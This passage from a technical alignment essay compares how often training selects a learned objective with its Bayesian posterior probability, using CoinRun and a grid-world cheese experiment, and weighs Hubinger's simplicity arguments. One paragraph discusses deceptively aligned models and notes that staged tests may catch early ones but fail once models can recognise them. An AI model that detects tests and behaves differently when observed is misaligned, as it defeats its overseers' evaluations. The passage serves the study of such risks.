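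In practice, the policies that collect the data are earlier stages of the same training run, so the generalised posterior still depends on the optimiser. Replacing the estimate G_n with the true regret, averaged over all the episodes a policy would produce in the environment, would give every run the same posterior. The odds between two policies would still depend on β. If the policies differ only in regret, halving β reduces odds of 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The choice of β matters less in the original CoinRun problem, because both objectives can reach zero regret there.

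### From functions to objectives

Many functions can implement the same objective. Two agents that always go right, for instance, compute different functions if they jump at different moments. An objective's posterior probability is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the functions that implement it, and its selection ratio is the average of their selection ratios, weighted by posterior probability. If two equally probable functions have selection ratios of 0.1 and 1.9, the pair has a ratio of 1. An optimiser can therefore depart from the posterior on individual functions and still reach each objective as often as Bayesian sampling would.

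The need to sum over functions also complicates arguments from simplicity. Hubinger compares objectives by the simplest model in each class, arguing that this usually approximates the whole class well. The approximation works only if each function's prior mass falls faster with complexity than the number of functions grows. Suppose one objective has a single function with prior mass 2^-100, while another has 2^20 functions with mass 2^-115 each. The second objective's total mass is 32 times larger, even though each of its functions has 32,768 times less mass than the first objective's function.

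Researchers also have to choose inputs that distinguish the objectives. Levels with the coin in other places are enough to distinguish "go right" from "reach the coin", although some agents may fit neither description. A deceptively aligned model has to be tested in situations where it could act on its own goal without being corrected. Hubinger expects staged situations of this kind to expose some early deceptive models, but to stop working once models can recognise them.

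No published study appears to have measured both the posterior probability and the optimiser probability of a learned objective. The experiments with many seeds estimate only the optimiser probability. Elliott and colleagues estimated learning coefficients around policies that training had reached, but these coefficients do not give the total posterior mass of an objective.

Their grid world may be small enough to compare training directly with posterior sampling. If the cheese were always in the corner during training, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" would earn the same reward. One could train 500 agents, move the cheese, and count how many still head for the corner. For comparison, one could draw 500 policies from the posterior based on true regret, using samplers that start independently of the trained agents. If the posterior odds were 99 to 1, about five of those policies would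 have the rarer objective. Samples of this size would be large enough to detect a tenfold difference between training and the posterior, but too small to measure the selection ratio precisely.
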